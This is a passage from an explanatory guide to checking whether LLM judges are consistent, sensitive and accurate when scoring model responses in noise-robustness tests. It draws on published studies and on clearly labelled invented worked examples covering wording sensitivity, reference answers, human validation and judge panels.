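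Ryu and colleagues had no such control. The open models in their study always chose the most probable token, so repeating the same text should nearly always have given the same verdict. But a response on the borderline between neutral and biased might have changed category after any small alteration. Their mildest noise, which changed about 2% of words, turned 116 verdicts from neutral to biased and 46 the other way across the four judges.

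Two features of *Jagged Judges* limit how far its percentages apply elsewhere. It deliberately used difficult, borderline items for most tasks, so verdicts on ordinary items would probably change less often. On scales from 1 to 5, it generally counted a change only if the rating moved by at least two points. In the invented crossed test, the judge effect of 0.4 could consist of 40 responses in every 100 losing one point each, and none of those changes would count under this rule.

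### Rewording the judge's instructions

The evaluator's own instructions to the judge can also change the verdicts, so two evaluators who word them differently may get different results from the same responses. This effect doesn't favour clean or noisy prompts if the instructions are the same for both.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this with 880 items and 25 judges. For example, they asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and then "Is the following statement accurate?", with the same statement and the same choice of YES or NO. They also repeated each wording unchanged to see how often the judge agreed with itself. Then they calculated

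agreement lost = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

The table gives the averages, leaving out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

| Judge's task | Possible answers | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
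| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Judges from the same company tend to make similar errors, and after allowing for this, only the first two losses were clearly larger than that.

Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the ratings that disagreed on the full scale differed by only one point. Grades from 1 to 5 should therefore change more often than yes-or-no answers, although many of the changes will be small.

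Subtracting the agreement rate between wordings from the agreement rate between repeats of the same wording can make an inconsistent judge look steady. Suppose a judge returns "yes" for an item with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Two verdicts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² if both use the first wording, q² + (1 − q)² if both use the second, and pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) if they use different wordings. Subtracting the third probability from the average of the first two leaves (p − q)².

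| Judge | "Yes" with first wording | "Yes" with second wording | Agreement between repeats | Agreement between wordings | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Inconsistent | 70% | 30% | 58% | 42% | 16 points |

The new wording reverses the usual verdict of both judges, but the inconsistent judge seems far less affected. Bellibatlu and colleagues found the same effect in a real judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. When they called it directly to rate coherence, its repeated ratings agreed 99.8% of the time, and agreement fell by 20.6 points when the wording changed. When they ran it through an agent harness, software that lets a model carry out longer tasks, its repeated ratings agreed only 68.4% of the time, and agreement fell by 12.4 points. The harness made the judge look less sensitive to wording because it made the ratings less consistent.

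The same problem affects flip rates for noisy prompts. A judge that changes 30% of its verdicts on identical repeats may change only slightly more when the prompt contains typos, even if the typos affect it strongly. Averaging several verdicts under each condition avoids this. In the example above, the inconsistent judge's share of "yes" verdicts falls by 40 points, from 70% to 30%, while the agreement rates differ by only 16 points. The crossed test has the same advantage because it compares average scores.

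## Testing whether a steady judge is also right

Suppose a judge gives every response 4 out of 5. Its flip rate is zero under any kind of noise, and the crossed test shows no judge effect. But it would also give 4 to a travel plan for the wrong island, so every model would look perfectly robust. A judge for noise tests must therefore be sensitive as well as consistent, meaning its scores must fall when responses get worse.

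A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

A quick first check is to give the judge responses of obvious quality. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, the judges also grade three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. For the Hawaii prompt, the controls could be a good plan, an equally good plan for Iceland, and a copy of the prompt. A judge that doesn't score the Hawaii plan well above the other two is useless for a noise test. A judge that passes could still miss the damage noise does, which is usually subtler.

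### Changes that should and shouldn't alter the verdict

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests whether a judge is both steady and right. It starts from responses with a known correct verdict and has a language model rewrite them. Some rewrites reverse the correct verdict, so the judge should change its verdict too. Others alter only the wording, length or layout, so the judge's verdict should stay the same.

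The table shows how often verdicts matched the expected one on two safety benchmarks, where the judge mostly answers yes or no. The figures are averages over GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Change to the response | Should the verdict change? | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the correct verdict | Yes | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Paraphrase | No | 57.5% | 71.7% |
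| Make it longer | No | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Alter blank lines, spaces or indentation | No | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% |
| None | No | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On FORTRESS, the judges did worst when the verdict should have changed. Individual judges scored from 30 to 70%, and guessing would give about 50%. An evaluator who tested only consistency would have missed this weakness.

The last row gives the baseline for unchanged responses. On a third benchmark, the judges graded student essays from 1 to 6. They matched the expected grade 37.5% of the time on unchanged essays and 35 to 52.5% of the time after layout changes, so layout may have had no effect on those grades. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout affects judges more than wording does, and suggest that typos might also disrupt them. The HarmBench results fit the first claim, but none of the tests used typos.

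Each of these tests had only about ten items. Five correct verdicts out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 24 to 76%, so the results are more useful for illustrating the method than for ranking the judges.

A fourth benchmark shows that the test items also need checking. A language model edited 16 records of AI agents' work to add a rule violation to each, and a person then had to correct 14 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations, and GPT-4o missed two. Without the corrections, a judge could have been marked wrong for missing a violation that the record didn't contain.

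### Damaging good texts by degrees

Noise may do only slight damage, so an evaluator also needs to know how small a loss the judge can detect. In *DHP Benchmark*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this by damaging good texts in several ways, with two levels of damage for longer texts. In news summaries of about 340 characters, for example, they deleted 10 or 50 characters, added 10 or 50 typos, and shuffled two sentences or all of them. They also replaced real names with fictional ones and added grammatical errors. The judge scored the original and damaged versions separately.

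The method tests whether a judge's scores fall when summaries are damaged, not whether they match human scores. When the summaries contained fictional names, GPT4-Turbo tended to give the originals moderate scores and the damaged versions much lower ones, while Llama 3 gave the originals high scores and the damaged versions moderate ones. Both judges detected the damage, but a comparison with human scores would favour whichever judge used the scale as the human raters did.

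For each kind of damage, Wang, Yuan and colleagues applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to 100 pairs of scores. This test ranks the differences by size, then compares the total rank of the drops with the total rank of the rises. If the judge hasn't noticed the damage, the totals should be similar. The test gives a p-value, which they convert into a discernment score, D:

D = log(p) ÷ log(0.05)

A p-value of 0.05 gives a D of 1, the threshold for detecting the damage, and a p-value of 0.0025 gives 2.

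If the judge grades several qualities, each has its own p-value. Ten experts voted on which quality each kind of damage should affect most, and their votes set the weights, w, in a combined p-value:

combined p = 1 ÷ (w₁ ÷ p₁ + w₂ ÷ p₂ + …)

Suppose the votes give coherence a weight of 0.4, consistency 0.1 and fluency 0.5, and two judges produce these p-values:

| Grade that the judge lowers most | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Combined p | D |
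|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 1.32 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.077 | 0.86 |

The second judge noticed that something was wrong but lowered the wrong grade, so it falls below the threshold.

Most judges had an average D above 1, but on summaries of scientific articles, every judge except GPT4-Turbo fell below 1 for at least one kind of damage. Although these models are old, newer judges may also have trouble with specialised material, so an evaluator should test a judge on the kind of text it will score.

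D measures how confidently we can say that scores fell, not how far they fell. A judge that takes 0.1 points off nearly every damaged text gets a high D, even if the damage made the texts useless. D also tends to rise with the number of texts. An evaluator should therefore report the average drop in score for each amount of damage. The test should also include the kinds of damage that noisy prompts cause, such as a plan that ignores the budget.

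### The same verdict and the same correct verdict

Order swapping shows whether a judge gives the same verdict twice, but both verdicts may be wrong. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. For each of 2,092 questions with known answers, they paired the correct answer with one containing a planted error. They made two more versions of each pair, one with more polished writing and one in which the flawed answer was about twice as long. Seven judges compared the answers in both orders.

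| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Same and correct | Same but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 95.3% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 86.5% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 72.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 71.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 61.0% | 19.9% |

When GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict twice, it was wrong about a quarter of the time (19.9 ÷ 80.9), compared with under 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude leads by 16 points on consistency alone, and by 34 points when the consistent verdicts must also be correct.

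Doubling the length of the flawed answer misled some judges. GPT-4o chose the correct answer both before and after this change in only 62.0% of pairs, compared with 92.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge with this weakness could miss the effect of noise if a garbled prompt leads the tested model to write a longer, less focused response.

The planted errors were invented facts, reversed logic, overstated claims and missing conditions. A judge's overall accuracy didn't predict how well it detected missing conditions. On 139 harder pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 76.3%, but got only 36.7% of the missing-condition pairs right. Llama-3.3-70B was third from last overall but got 56.7% of them right. These figures are imprecise because there were only 30 such pairs. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also weaker on missing conditions in the full set, with 86% correct compared with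 97 to 99% for the other errors. This weakness matters for noise tests because a model that misses a misspelled "toddler" may write a fluent plan that leaves out the child.

The scores also depend on the source of the planted errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers to 200 of the questions, the judges' scores fell by an average of 17.8 points, although GPT-4o rated these errors about as subtle as the originals. The judges' ranking stayed similar, except on missing conditions. Planted errors are therefore more useful for choosing a judge than for estimating how many real losses it will miss.

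### Judging without a reference answer

A judge may accept a bad response because it lacks knowledge of what a good one should contain. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested this in three languages. They first measured each judge's knowledge of the task, then had the judge mark answers as correct or incorrect, with and without a reference answer in the prompt. They also varied where the reference appeared.

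Without reference answers, the judges tended to give credit to incorrect answers. Adding references changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the effect was typically smaller. A comparison with human labels suggests that the changes were generally improvements. Kranti and Vajjala recommend checking a judge on a sample with reference answers before using it without them.

Judges can also grade too generously. Girrbach and colleagues found that judges without a reference gave mostly high grades, because most responses seem good in isolation. If a judge gives 5 out of 5 both to an excellent plan and to one that ignores the budget, its grades will not show the loss in quality.

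For a judge that accepts or rejects responses, we can calculate how much of a loss it hides. Let g be the share of responses that are good, a the share of good responses that the judge accepts, and b the share of bad responses that it accepts:

reported share of good responses = a × g + b × (1 − g)

If a and b are the same for clean and noisy-prompt responses, subtracting one reported share from the other gives

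reported drop = (a − b) × true drop

*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but less than 25% of incorrect ones. If a judge accepts 96% of good responses and 75% of bad ones (a = 0.96, b = 0.75), the measured drop is only 21% of the true drop. If noise reduced the share of good responses from 90% to 70%, the measured drop would be 4.2 percentage points instead of 20.

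A judge can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested legal question answering with official reference answers. In 10.8% of cases, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, while in only 0.9% it accepted one that people rejected. It sometimes rejected answers that were correct but not specific enough.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps a judge when it gives the only acceptable answer but does harm when it is one of many, as in open-ended tasks. In one test, a judge with neither a reference nor background knowledge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect items) of 0.645. This rose to 0.852 when the judge was given relevant knowledge and to 0.919 when it was given the reference instead. When the judge checked summaries, however, the reference led it to flag correct sentences as errors, though this effect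 may have been chance.

Using the clean response as the reference in a noise test would cause the same problem as a rubric criterion that insists on Maui, because the judge may mark down an equally good plan for Kauai. Giving the judge a list of relevant facts, such as which journeys between islands require a flight, is safer. Even with a good reference, a judge can still be wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges become unreliable when the reference contradicts what they learned in training.

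### Comparing the judge with people in each condition

The most direct way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with human verdicts on the responses it will score. Bavaresco (2025) recommends doing this for each task, since judges' agreement with people varied both between tasks and within them. For a noise test, the evaluator should calculate agreement separately for responses to clean prompts and responses to noisy ones.

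The evaluator draws a random sample of requests and shuffles the responses to the clean and noisy prompts. At least two people rate each response against the clean prompt, without knowing which prompt produced it or what the judge decided. Seeing the judge's verdict can influence the raters. Li, Liu and colleagues note that this may have inflated the 91.7% agreement in one of their checks.

Here are the results of an invented test with 200 responses of each kind:

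| | Clean responses | Noisy-prompt responses |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| Judge accepts | 160 (80%) | 154 (77%) |
| Good responses that the judge accepts | 152 of 160 (95%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| Bad responses that the judge accepts | 8 of 40 (20%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Agreement with people | 92% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.48 |

When noise was added to the prompts, the share of responses that people rated as good fell by 20 points. The share that the judge rated as good fell by only 3 points, because the judge accepted many more of the bad responses when the prompt was noisy. An evaluator who combined the clean and noisy samples would find 84.5% agreement between the judge and people, and might conclude that the judge was good enough.

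Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the clean responses, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.75. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports kappa because raw agreement looks high when most answers are correct. It also reports results separately for each condition, which here is language. Its three judges agreed with each other on 97.5 to 98.7% of short answers in Kiswahili and 92.8 to 96.4% in English.

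Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of responses in one condition and wrongly rejects 10% in the other can have similar agreement in both, yet considerably distort the measured drop between them. The evaluator should therefore report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, as in the table.

These error rates can also correct the judge's results on a larger set of responses that nobody has labelled. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

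true share of good responses = (reported share − b) ÷ (a − b)

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of correct ones, even with reference answers. It marked 32.5% of all answers correct. The formula corrects that share to (0.325 − 0.170) ÷ (0.927 − 0.170), or about 20%.

In the invented test, correcting the noisy-prompt result with the error rates for that condition gives (0.77 − 0.50) ÷ (0.95 − 0.50) = 60%, which is right. Using the error rates from clean responses gives 76%, a drop of only 4 points. Li, Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied error rates from their full dataset to easier parts of it, and 30 of the 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%.

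The sample must contain enough bad responses to estimate b. In the invented test, the judge's acceptance rate for bad responses is 30 percentage points higher in the noisy condition, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 47 points. If a model rarely writes bad responses, even 200 labels may include too few.

Human labels can also be wrong or disputed. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai law essay scores of 1, 7 and 8, while three judge models gave it 5.5 or 6. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that it omitted the decisive legal provision. An evaluator should report how often people agree with each other, since we can't expect a judge model to agree with them much more often.

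It also helps to read the cases where the judge and the labels disagree. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) compared judges with people on 93 answers, and a review of the disagreements found two faulty reference answers. In the same study, telling the judge not to reward long answers lowered its agreement with people from 92% to 89%. A sensible change to the instructions can make the judge worse, so the evaluator should validate it again after each change.

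Validation on one kind of text also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. In *BabelJudge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B met the paper's reliability threshold in three of four languages, but in Swahili it gave the same verdict in both orders only 48% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found that their accuracy could fall to near chance on kinds of input absent from their validation. A noise test therefore needs human labels for samples of every type and level of noise it uses.

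### Combining several judges

If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. In practice, judges often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when one judge marked a medical response wrongly, three other judges repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected from independent errors. The median of the three never beat the most accurate single judge, although the study picked that judge using the same data, which gave the single judge an advantage. Dev and colleagues also found that their best panel of three was only as accurate as the best single judges, at 90.6%.

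Voting can even make generosity worse. Take three judges with the rates from AICET, and assume that their errors are independent:

| Rule for accepting a response | Good responses accepted | Bad responses accepted | Share of the true drop reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts it | 96% | 75% | 21% |
| At least two of three accept it | 99.5% | 84% | 15% |
| All three accept it | 88% | 42% | 46% |

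Each judge accepts most bad responses, so a majority usually does too. AICET found that majority voting helped only slightly and proposed letting a minority of judges veto a response. In the table, when any one judge can veto a response, the panel detects more than twice as much of the drop but also rejects more good responses. The veto would be less effective if the judges made the same errors.

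Another option is to give better judges more weight. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do this without human labels by adding a number for each judge, s, to the preference formula:

probability that the judge prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−((quality of A − quality of B) ÷ s))

Their program estimates response quality and each judge's s together. A judge that often contradicts itself tends to get a large s, which reduces its influence. On a set of news summaries, this weighting raised the correlation between the panel's ranking and human scores from 0.494 to 0.505.

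The method rewards consistency rather than accuracy. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a consistent bias, such as a preference for long responses, no method can distinguish them from an accurate majority without ground truth.

### Finding the verdicts that people should check

Since people can't check every verdict, it helps to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. Disagreement among judges is an obvious sign, but it misses the errors that they share. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk for each item from three signals:

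- how close the panel is to being evenly split, according to a statistical model of the judges
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its confidence differs from what the other judges' verdicts predict
- how much the verdict depends on the order of the responses or the judge's instructions

They convert each signal to a percentile between 0 and 1, which shows how unusual it is among similar items. If the percentiles are u, c and v, the risk score is

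risk = 1 − ((1 − u) × (1 − c) × (1 − v))^(1/3)

On one item, four of five judges chose the wrong response. The percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which gave a risk of 0.955. On another item, the panel was unanimous but disagreed with the human label. The third signal was at the top of its range, and the risk was 0.967.

On a large set of chatbot comparisons, the panel's majority vote disagreed with the human preference 34.3% of the time. Among the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, it disagreed 19.5% of the time. When simpler measures of uncertainty were used to choose the half, the disagreement rate was at least 22.2%. Among items with identical votes from the same judges, where the votes could not distinguish wrong verdicts from correct ones, the risk score was higher for a wrong verdict than for a correct one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

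Almost one in five of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores still disagreed with people, so a low score doesn't make a verdict reliable. Using the score to decide which verdicts people check can also introduce an error into a noise test. If the responses to noisy prompts have higher risk scores, people will check more of them, and if people are stricter than the judge, the average grade for noisy prompts will fall partly because people graded more of those responses. To avoid this, whenever people check one response, they should also grade the other response to the same request.
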